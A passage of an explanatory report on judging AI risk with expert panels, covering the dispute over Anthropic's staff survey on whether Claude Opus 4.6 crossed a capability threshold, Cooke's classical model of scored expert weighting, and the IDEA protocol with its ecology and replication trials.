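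Even a fourfold gain in this stricter sense would speed up AI progress less than fourfold, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Redwood approximates the speed of research as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how much faster people work and C is how much more of that computing power they have. If people work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

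Redwood also assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and that training models with more computing power produces the rest. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third). With Redwood's own guess of 1.55, the same formula gives about 1.2 times.

Redwood considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent L, and with these a fourfold productivity gain would make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. The same survey answer could therefore mean that Anthropic was well short of its threshold of doubled progress or had already passed it. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the one it observed, while under Redwood's formula it would take a little over fivefold.

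Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and how long people spent answering, or to let an outside group question the staff. Redwood cared more about hearing from employees who had thought carefully about the different meanings of productivity than about getting a representative sample. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate AI's effect on research, though such employees may also have the most settled opinions.

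### Interests on every side

A general wish to help the company does not predict the survey result, because employees have financial reasons both to understate and to overstate what their company's model can do. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, and a model that crosses a safety threshold may bring delays and expense. But employees also gain if customers believe that the model is extremely capable. Motivated reasoning could therefore explain either of the answers that Anthropic's staff gave in the same survey, where they reported large productivity gains and denied that the model could replace a junior colleague.

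A yes would also have added few formal requirements in this case. Crossing the threshold would have required certain security measures and a written argument that the risks from a model with harmful goals were acceptable. Anthropic already had the security measures in place and had promised to publish the argument whatever the survey found. It made that promise so that compliance would not depend on difficult judgements of this kind, which was a good way to reduce the temptation to answer no.

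In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that crossing the threshold would probably have required Anthropic to pause AI development under its original commitments. Crossing it could also have brought unwelcome publicity.

Safety researchers have interests too, since their funding and standing depend partly on other people taking the risks seriously, and this could lead them to exaggerate. Reviewers such as METR also need companies to keep giving them access, which could make them too lenient. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the power to veto its review, though Anthropic published no objection and removed nothing. METR then criticised the company's evidence but endorsed its conclusion, a combination one would not expect from either interest alone.

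Redwood thought the real gain was much smaller than fourfold. This estimate also does not fit a simple story, since a group that wanted to cause alarm could have repeated the fourfold figure.

Critics of the companies may also be defending public positions. Barnett's institute has long argued that advanced AI development should stop, and people who have called AI overhyped for years would be embarrassed to be wrong. Mowshowitz strongly criticised Anthropic's procedure, but he broadly accepted that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold and had not reached it. A critic's stake, like an employee's, is not evidence of whether a claim is true, and it does not weaken the objection about the 50% cut-off.

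Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that, in surveys from August, 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Wishful thinking could produce this gap, because it can distort forecasts more easily than judgements of present abilities, which anyone can check. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they may see evidence of progress that the public does not. The public's expectations may also be too low, since the public underestimated AI progress more than experts did in past forecasts. The difference of 52 percentage points means that the two groups understood the question differently or that at least one of them is badly wrong about the chances,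 but it does not show which group is wrong.

An expert's statement should persuade people less when the expert has a stake in the answer. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A disinterested expert would say "not crossed" 95% of the time if the model had not crossed it, and 10% of the time if it had. Hearing that statement should lower the outsider's estimate to about 1%. If an expert with a stake would also say "not crossed" 95% of the time when it is true, but 60% of the time when it is false, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. The interested expert's statement is much weaker evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold, but it is still evidence.

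People can also be wrong without having a stake in the answer. The economists in METR's trial had no obvious stake in whether AI tools worked, and their forecast was the furthest from the measured result. There is little evidence that such stakes distort AI forecasts in general, since industry professionals on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered much like its other experts. Industry professionals could still be biased on questions about their own employer.

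Researchers could look for such bias by giving Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators the same access to a model and asking both groups for the percentage chance that it has crossed a threshold. If the staff consistently gave lower chances, and later evidence favoured the outsiders, this would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning than the fact that Anthropic pays the staff.

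## Cooke's classical model, from volcanoes to ice sheets

Anthropic's staff survey gave every participant one vote, although nobody had tested how well they could judge such a question. Under the classical model, experts first take a test, and those who score higher have more influence on the final answer. Roger Cooke, of the mathematics department at Delft University of Technology, developed the method with colleagues in the 1980s. Analysts applied it early on to nuclear safety, and later to food poisoning, invasive fish, air traffic control and sea-level rise.

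### Scoring calibration

The experts answer two sets of questions. Target questions matter for the decision, but the organisers cannot answer them from existing data. An example is how much a melting ice sheet will add to sea level by 2100. Seed questions come from the same field, but the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, the expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first value, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The first and third values are therefore the ends of a 90% range.

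The three values divide all possible answers into four intervals. For a calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these probabilities p₁ to p₄, and let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N seed questions whose true answers did fall in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch with this statistic:

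r = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum, and r is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert, answering N independent questions, would by chance get a value of r at least as large as the one observed. Analysts approximate this probability using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the approximation improves as N grows. A score near 0 means a calibrated expert would hardly ever do so badly.

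Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | r | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for a calibrated expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For A, the statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889), or about 0.9. For B, it is 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444), or about 15.0. Two of the ten truths fell outside A's 90% ranges, one more than expected. A's score of 0.83 is still the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half a truth to fall in some intervals. Six of the ten truths fell outside B's ranges.

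The score also falls when an expert errs consistently in one direction. If all ten true values fell between an expert's median and 95% quantile, they would all be inside the expert's 90% ranges, but the score would be only about 0.001, lower than B's. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate AI progress could therefore score badly even if their ranges contained every outcome.

### Information, weights and the cut-off

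Since calibrated ranges can still be uselessly wide, the model has a second score for how narrow they are. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel named, extends them to include the truth if it is known, and usually adds 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within that expert's four intervals. If R is the width of the whole range and d₁ to d₄ are the widths of the four intervals, the information score for one question is:

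p₁ ln(p₁R/d₁) + p₂ ln(p₂R/d₂) + p₃ ln(p₃R/d₃) + p₄ ln(p₄R/d₄)

On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. In this example, halving the width of the 90% range roughly doubles the score. An expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

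weight = calibration × information, if calibration ≥ α; otherwise 0

Calibration matters far more than information in this product, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration. If B is twice as informative as A, B's weight before any cut-off is 0.0036 and A's is 0.83, which gives A 99.6% of the total. B would have to be about 460 times as informative as A to get the same weight. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

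To choose the cut-off, the analyst combines the experts' answers under each possible value of α and scores each combined forecast on the seed questions, as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the value that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke included a cut-off so that experts can maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they really believe. Many experts end up with no weight. With "global" weights, which are the same for every question, one expert had all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. With "item" weights, which give an expert less influence on questions where that expert's range is unusually wide, one expert had all the weight in 13.

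Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities for every possible value. Many people average the quantiles instead, which can give a badly misleading result. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution that extends from about 0 to 11 and so preserves the disagreement.

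### The Montserrat volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano, on the small Caribbean island of Montserrat, began erupting in 1995. The authorities had to decide which parts of the island people could safely occupy, and to reconsider as the volcano's behaviour changed. Cooke and colleagues describe the classical model as a key aid to decisions during the eruption, which they date from 1995 to 2018. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory repeatedly consulted panels of scientists and built up a large record of how well they performed.

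Few panels have such a record on the subject they advise on. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, nevertheless left Montserrat out of their comparison of weighting methods, because the comparison treated panels as independent and many of the same scientists had sat on several of them. The comparison therefore provides no evidence on whether weighting improved the Montserrat forecasts.

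For other volcanoes, the effect of the weights varied a lot. Eighteen experts answered 17 seed questions for a study of Tristan da Cunha, a volcanic island in the South Atlantic. With equal weights, their combined forecast had a calibration score of 0.17. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert, which raised the calibration score to 0.99 and multiplied the information score by three and a half. On seed questions that Colson and Cooke had held back when setting the weights, performance weighting still scored 2.6 times as high as equal weighting. But in a study of Vesuvius and the nearby Campi Flegrei, it scored 16% lower than equal weighting on the held-back questions.

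### The ice sheets

In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level, which computer models of the time could not reliably predict. Ten experts answered 11 seed questions and gave quantiles for each ice sheet's contribution by 2100 and 2200 under different amounts of warming. Colson and Cooke's scores on the seed questions show the effect of weighting the experts.

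| Combined forecast | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Global performance weights | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| Item performance weights | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The equally weighted forecast was already well calibrated, so the weights mainly narrowed the ranges. Global weights did this by relying on only one expert. But on held-back questions, the forecast with global weights scored 12% lower than the equally weighted one. The test used only a handful of questions, but it doesn't support preferring global weights to equal ones in this study.

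Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the experts' answers and proposed a "consensus" distribution instead. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that this amounted to averaging the experts' quantiles. When they tried the same approach on 33 panels, the result had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of them. They also corrected de Vries and van de Wal's belief that Bamber and Aspinall had weighted experts by their self-rated expertise, since the analysis never used those ratings.

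A larger panel, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, met in 2018. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) found that a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 was within the 90% range if emissions are high. This is more than twice the upper value in the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. With 5°C of warming, the panel's combined forecast gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200. Some melting processes tend to occur together, and allowing for this raised the estimates by about 15%. Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners consider scenarios above 2 metres. Their advice thus depended more on the upper end of the range than on the median, as advice about a rare AI disaster would.

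The weights in this study were unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for each of the 560 ways to leave out three of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests can validate the weighting method, but not a particular set of weights.

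### Whether the weights improve forecasts

Experts need some kind of check. Of the 320 experts in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, 233 had a calibration score of 0.05 or less. If all had been calibrated, about 16 would have scored that low by chance. About a third of them scored below 0.0001. This is much broader evidence about professionals than the single embankment and the pneumonia estimates that Yudkowsky cited. A low score does not always mean overconfidence, because experts also score low when their estimates are consistently too high or too low.

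Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke judged both on all the seed questions. But this comparison favours performance weights, because the same questions determined the weights. Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. In each of 14 earlier studies, he removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the missing one. Performance weights won in nine of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in nine or more about 21% of the time.

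Colson and Cooke object that Clemen's test was biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it 20%. If it lands heads five times in ten, both have done equally well, and their equally weighted average is a correct 50%. But if the test holds out one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better on the remaining nine tosses and, under a simple weighting rule, gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the test scores it against the held-out tail. Holding out a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift the forecast away from the outcome used to test it.

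This objection is sound, but the example uses two equally good experts who disagree strongly, which makes the bias look as large as possible. Colson and Cooke tested the methods by setting global weights with about 80% of the seed questions and comparing results on the rest, averaging over every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. However, their typical advantage was smaller on the held-back questions, where the product of calibration and information was 1.4 times as high as with equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and test them.

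By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had data from 49 studies, and performance weights had done better in 42 of them. Cooke invented the model and took part in most of this research, so he has an interest in the result. But the data are public, and Clemen's less favourable test also used them.

Performance weights won these tests despite being less well calibrated on average. Across the 49 studies, their average calibration score on held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. But their ranges were narrower, which raised the information score by more than the calibration score fell. This is a good trade-off for many decisions, but it is less attractive in AI risk assessment, where narrow ranges that turn out to be wrong could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

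Cooke and colleagues also examined how close the forecasts' medians were to the truth. People who want a single figure usually average the experts' medians. The typical error of that average was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median and 1.65 times that of the item-weighted distribution's median. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

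These ratios imply that performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with the equally weighted distribution. Most of the improvement over the shortcut came from asking experts for ranges and combining their probabilities correctly, neither of which requires seed questions.

### Skill and luck

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested this in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* by scrambling the panels in 44 studies. For each seed question, they shuffled the panel's answers among imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, their scores should look like those of the imaginary experts. If some were consistently better than others, the real panel should have a higher best score and a lower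 worst score than most scrambled panels.

Marti and colleagues scrambled each panel 1,000 times. In 33 of the 44 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than at least 80% of the scrambled averages. The 2013 ice-sheet panel's average was higher than 95% of them. Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on 49 studies. In 20 of these, the real average was higher than 95% of the scrambled averages, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimated that the differences between experts might still be due to luck in about a fifth of the studies.

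This is strong evidence that experts differ, but it does not show that the differences last. An expert who is tired or distracted throughout a session will do badly on most of the questions, and this will show up in the test as a real difference. This hardly matters if the target questions are part of the same session, since those answers will suffer too. It would matter if an AI company tested its experts once and used the same weights for every model it released over the next two years.

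Another dispute concerns what the seed questions measure. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to measure reliably and validly how much someone knows about a subject. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) replied that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance in their evaluation.

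That is a good answer to the claim that weights bring no benefit, at least for questions like the seed questions. It does not fully answer the point about validity. Experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, but the data seldom show how they did on the target questions, because the true answers to those rarely become available. This gap is more serious the less the seed questions resemble the target questions.

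Other ways of deciding which experts to trust have a worse record. Colson and Cooke cite research on six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their experience and publications, but not their performance. Weighting experts by scientific citations could also produce very poorly calibrated forecasts. These findings are a reason not to give famous AI researchers extra weight without testing them, but they are not an argument against weighting all experts equally.

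### Seed questions for AI risk

Experts should be able to reason about a seed question without knowing the answer. The question should also be precise and close to the target questions. Organisers can take the answers from unpublished data, forthcoming reports or new analyses of existing data. They used ten seed questions in most of the 33 studies.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the North American Great Lakes that is a useful model because its questions were counterfactual. Nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. They also answered 13 seed questions about 2006 figures that government agencies published later, such as the weight of fish landed and spending on sport fishing. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Their combined forecast scored 0.04 with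 equal weights and 0.93 with performance weights, which relied on only two experts. The two combined forecasts had similar medians, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

Estimates of AI uplift require a similar comparison with a hypothetical world in which attackers have no AI help. The closest seed questions would come from uplift trials whose results are not yet public. Forecasters have answered such questions about Active Site's laboratory trial, including what percentage of novices would complete the tasks. But these trials take months and are still rare, so they would supply only a few of the ten questions.

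Unreleased benchmark results are much easier to obtain. Before publishing a new model's scores, an evaluator such as METR could ask a panel for quantiles on each score. The organisers would have to exclude anyone who had already seen the results, which may include many of the developer's own staff.

A bigger difficulty is that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent. If one burst of progress put all ten true values in the same interval, even a calibrated expert could score no higher than about 0.001, below expert B's score. Even weaker dependence would make the weights partly reflect who had correctly guessed the overall pace of progress in one particular year. Choosing benchmarks in unrelated fields, and models released at different times, would help somewhat.

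Counts of incidents and losses are closer to actual harm. A panel could estimate next year's total of cyber-enabled losses reported to the FBI, or how many cases a public database of AI incidents will add in six months. The FBI's figures appear regularly, much like the reports in the Great Lakes study. But both counts depend on voluntary reports, so an expert could do well by understanding how people report incidents, without knowing much about how often they occur.

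A mixture of all these questions seems best, but people would argue about the proportions. Someone who thinks that benchmark scores are weak evidence about real dangers would object to a test based mostly on them. The organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet study often spent more time agreeing on which seed questions to use than producing them. If the weights are as unstable for AI as they were for ice sheets, the choice of seed questions could largely determine the final estimate.

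The organisers should therefore fix the questions and the weighting rule before anyone sees the scores. Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, quote four principles of Cooke's that support this: outsiders must be able to check the data and the experts' names, organisers must test the estimates against evidence, the method must encourage honest answers, and nobody may judge the experts in advance.

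A study can test experts separately on different subjects. For a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, organisers spread 72 experts over 134 panels. An AI study could have separate panels, each with its own seed questions, on what models can do, how much they help in a laboratory and how well institutions would detect an attack. That way, a virologist's bad guess about a coding benchmark wouldn't reduce their influence over the laboratory estimates.

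### From seed questions to catastrophes

Skill on seed questions does not always carry over to other subjects. In research that Colson and Cooke cite, experts did no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, and their scores did not predict how well they judged matters in their own field. A record of forecasting elections or oil prices may therefore be a poor basis for weighting people's views on AI. Questions about benchmark scores are closer to the subject, but they are still very different from asking how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity.

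Climate researchers have the same difficulty. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that experts can be hard to calibrate against known data when they assess unprecedented events driven by poorly understood processes. The ice-sheet panels at least dealt with physical processes that scientists can observe on a smaller scale. An AI catastrophe would also depend on what attackers, companies and governments decide to do. Colson and Cooke note that if an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, nobody may have the expertise to predict it.

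Rare events also pose a mathematical problem. The classical model tests whether the truth falls outside an expert's 5% and 95% quantiles as often as it should, but most estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 5%. Suppose the organisers also asked for a 99% quantile, the value that the truth should exceed only once in a hundred questions. For a calibrated expert, the chance that the truth would not exceed this value in any of ten questions is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). For an expert whose 99% quantile is actually exceeded 5% of the time, the chance is still about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Ten seed questions can therefore hardly distinguish the two experts, although the second underestimates the risk by a factor of five.

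Weights could still change the result greatly. If answers to a few seed questions shifted all the weight from a typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate over AI risk to a typical concerned participant, the estimated probability of an existential catastrophe would rise more than a hundredfold. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so there is no evidence yet that this shift would make the estimate more accurate.

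The incentive for honesty is also weaker on the target questions. An expert who wants a high weight does best to answer the seed questions honestly, because the organisers will score them, but they may never be able to score an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An AI company's employee, or a campaigner against AI, could give careful ranges for ten benchmark results, earn a high weight, and then skew their estimate of catastrophic risk.

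## The IDEA protocol in ecology and research replication

In the classical model, experts hardly discuss the questions, because discussion could make their errors more alike. The IDEA protocol allows discussion, but only between two rounds of private estimates. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues, many of them at the University of Melbourne, assembled it from parts of older methods. The name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate.

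### The four stages

Before the first stage, the organisers explain the common biases and go through practice questions. In the Investigate stage, each expert researches the questions separately and sends private estimates to a facilitator. Experts may consult anyone outside the group, but they cannot anchor on other members' estimates because they have not seen them.

In the Discuss stage, the facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates and asks those who gave the highest and lowest to explain their reasoning. This is meant to reveal whether members have read a question differently and to make them consider evidence against their own view. Considering such evidence should reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Discussion may also reduce availability bias, since a colleague may know of cases that a member did not think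 of.

In the Estimate stage, experts answer again in private, so they can change their minds without embarrassment or disregard a senior colleague's view without giving offence. In the Aggregate stage, the organisers combine these second answers mathematically, usually with equal weights, though they can also weight experts by their performance on seed questions. Fraser, Bush and colleagues explain in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (2023) that this limits groupthink, because members never have to agree on a single answer.

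None of the stages deals directly with motivated reasoning. An expert who wants a particular answer has to hear the arguments against it, but can then give the same answer again. Anonymity also removes some of the accountability that might discourage this.

### The four-step question

To estimate a quantity, such as the number of reefs with bleached coral next year, each expert answers four questions in this order:

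1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give their best guess third, so that they first think about what could produce an extreme result and do not anchor on the guess when they set their limits. They also choose their own confidence level, because in earlier experiments experts were less overconfident this way than when the organisers told them to give, say, an 80% range. However, Fraser and colleagues cite a study that provides evidence against asking in this order.

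When experts estimate the probability of a single event, IDEA leaves out the fourth question, and their lowest and highest values then have no clear meaning. If an expert says that the chance of an election upset is between 10% and 30%, no outcome can show whether the range was right. An expert's range for the chance of an AI catastrophe would have the same problem. The organisers use the lowest and highest values mainly to improve the best guess.

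### Rescaling the ranges

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that nobody can compare directly. The organisers therefore stretch or shrink each range to a common level. If an expert gives a lowest value l, a highest value u and a best guess b with confidence m, the range at confidence j is:

new lowest value = b − (b − l) × j/m

new highest value = b + (u − b) × j/m

Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 30 and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 10 and 60, but the organisers want 90% ranges. The ratio j/m is 90/60 = 1.5, so the new lowest value is 30 − 20 × 1.5 = 0 and the new highest value is 30 + 30 × 1.5 = 75.

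This formula assumes that a range widens in proportion to the confidence. At 100% confidence the same expert's range would end at 80, as if higher values were impossible. Most distributions have longer tails. If the expert's beliefs followed a normal curve on each side of the best guess, the 90% range would be nearly twice as wide as the 60% range, running from about −9 to 89. The formula's 90% range of 0 to 75 would contain the truth only about 79% of the time, so a calibrated expert would look overconfident. Shrinking a range would make the expert look underconfident, because a normal 95% range cut down to "80%" would still contain the truth about 90% of the time.

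In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) defend the formula as a simple way to display the answers for discussion. Experts see their rescaled ranges before the second round and can change any that misrepresent their views. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that the four questions do not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how much of the remaining probability lies above the range and how much below. Analysts who want to use the answers in the classical model have to make assumptions about both.

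### The geopolitical tournament

Researchers developed the protocol during the IARPA forecasting tournament that also produced the first superforecasters. Over four years from 2011, 150 participants used it to answer at least some of 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. The participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts and worked remotely, typically in groups of ten.

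Most participants who answered at least four questions were more accurate and better calibrated after discussion, and gave narrower ranges. From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best performers in their own group. This group did better than the others in 2013–14, and performance weights improved its forecasts slightly more, but its lead was not statistically significant.

### The Great Barrier Reef

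Hemming and colleagues' test in ecology can separate the effects of averaging from those of discussion. In 2016, 76 people with varied knowledge of Australia's Great Barrier Reef estimated 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, including water temperature, the coral trout catch and the density of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish. The organisers randomly divided them into eight groups, which worked by email for about five weeks. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds, and 13 of the 14 questions could be scored.

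Hemming and colleagues measured the error of the best guesses on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible score. The table gives the median errors.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Groups (average of members' answers) | 0.032 | 0.027 |

A typical group's error after discussion was 0.015 lower than a typical individual's error before it. Averaging accounts for 0.008 to 0.010 of this reduction and the second round for 0.005 to 0.007, depending on which step is counted first. An organisation that only averaged several people's private answers would therefore have got more than half of the benefit without discussion.

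Calibration, by contrast, did not improve with averaging alone. Before discussion, the 80% ranges of both individuals and groups contained the truth about 69% of the time. After discussion, the figure for groups rose to 77%, equivalent to one more question out of 13. Averaging may have failed because Hemming and colleagues averaged the ends of the ranges, a shortcut that Cooke and colleagues warn against. This made a group's range about as wide as a typical member's, even when its members strongly disagreed.

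Some of the largest improvements came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. In a group of ten, an answer of 60 adds 6 to the average, so one such mistake can put the group's estimate far above the true value.

The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from a second chance to think. However, participants said that seeing other people's estimates helped them notice misreadings. The median participant revised only three of the 13 best guesses and seven of the ranges. Participants typically improved about two-thirds of the best guesses they revised.

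IDEA did not remove anchoring or availability bias. Hemming and colleagues suspected that participants had anchored on the past data supplied with some questions, and recommended withholding such data until the discussion. During the exercise, newspapers began to report coral bleaching almost daily, mostly in the north of the reef, and participants raised their estimates of bleaching on reefs in the cooler south. Hemming and colleagues saw this as a sign of availability bias, but heat in the north is also some evidence about the south, so part of the increase may have been reasonable.

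### Predicting which findings replicate

The largest test of IDEA was the repliCATS project, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Groups estimated the chance that published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that a new study would get a statistically significant result in the same direction. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of the data, the project covered 4,000 published claims, plus 25 in a pilot study.

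*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the pilot. Five groups of five people, mostly early-career psychologists, met for two days and assessed 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. For 84% of the claims, the average final estimate was on the correct side of 50%.

Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Those that improved moved 13 percentage points towards the truth on average, and those that got worse moved 11 points away from it. The net gain across all estimates was about 3 points. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, a modest improvement given that individual scores before discussion ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Wide ranges were a useful warning of inaccuracy, since before discussion an estimate whose range was 10 points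 wider was typically about 2.4 points further from the correct answer.

Fraser and colleagues advise caution about the 84%, because the replication results were already public and some participants may have known them. The facilitators asked anyone confident of knowing a result to stay out of that discussion, but they could still use the knowledge in their own estimates.

Later tests on new replications gave lower figures. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked the project's forecasts against 37 replications. The IDEA groups were right about 68% of them, with a range of 59% to 78%, presumably because the project combined the answers in 38 ways. Prediction markets, in which people traded contracts that paid out according to the result, were right about 73%, a difference of about two claims. Both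 methods had a 0.76 chance of ranking a finding that replicated above one that didn't, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but these use the best-performing metric for each method. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* had cited early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. The larger comparison shows no such advantage, though the groups left a written record of their reasons, which market prices do not provide.

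The results were weakest for research done in a hurry. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), IDEA groups assessed 100 claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and other teams tried to replicate 29 of them. Experienced participants correctly predicted the outcome for 61% of these 29 claims and beginners for 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since 19 of the claims replicated, someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been correct for 66% of them.

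The experienced participants expected 65% of the claims to replicate, almost exactly the true share, but they had little ability to tell which ones would. Discussion hardly changed their overall expectation, which rose from 64.7% to 64.8%.

### Training risk analysts to notice bias

An IDEA exercise starts with a briefing on biases. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training works on professionals who contribute to an unnamed European government's official assessment of threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. The sample included 71 analysts, more than half of all those in the country, and 118 master's students for comparison. Of these, 56 analysts and 116 students completed the study's two questionnaires.

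The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked together on a business case about whether a racing team should compete. The case is based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* and shows how people can overlook evidence against a plan. Before and after the training, participants answered questions that measured whether they tested an idea by looking for evidence that would confirm it or could disprove it. Some questions were about national risks and others about unrelated subjects.

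Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students on both kinds of question, though Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected them to do better only on questions about national risks. Training reduced the bias by a similar amount in both groups. After training, the analysts' answers still showed confirmation bias on more than a third of the questions.

The training also slightly reduced the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. Both groups still had it afterwards, and how biased people thought they were was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. An expert's claim to have guarded against bias is therefore poor evidence that they did.

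Heerma van Voss and colleagues swapped the two sets of questions for half of the participants, which ruled out the possibility that the scores improved because one set was easier. But there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The second questionnaire came straight after the training, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts. It also did not measure anchoring, availability or overconfidence, and nobody scored the analysts' actual risk estimates. Earlier research suggests that such training can carry over to real decisions, but this study gives no direct evidence that the training would make a national risk assessment more accurate.

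### Objections to letting experts talk

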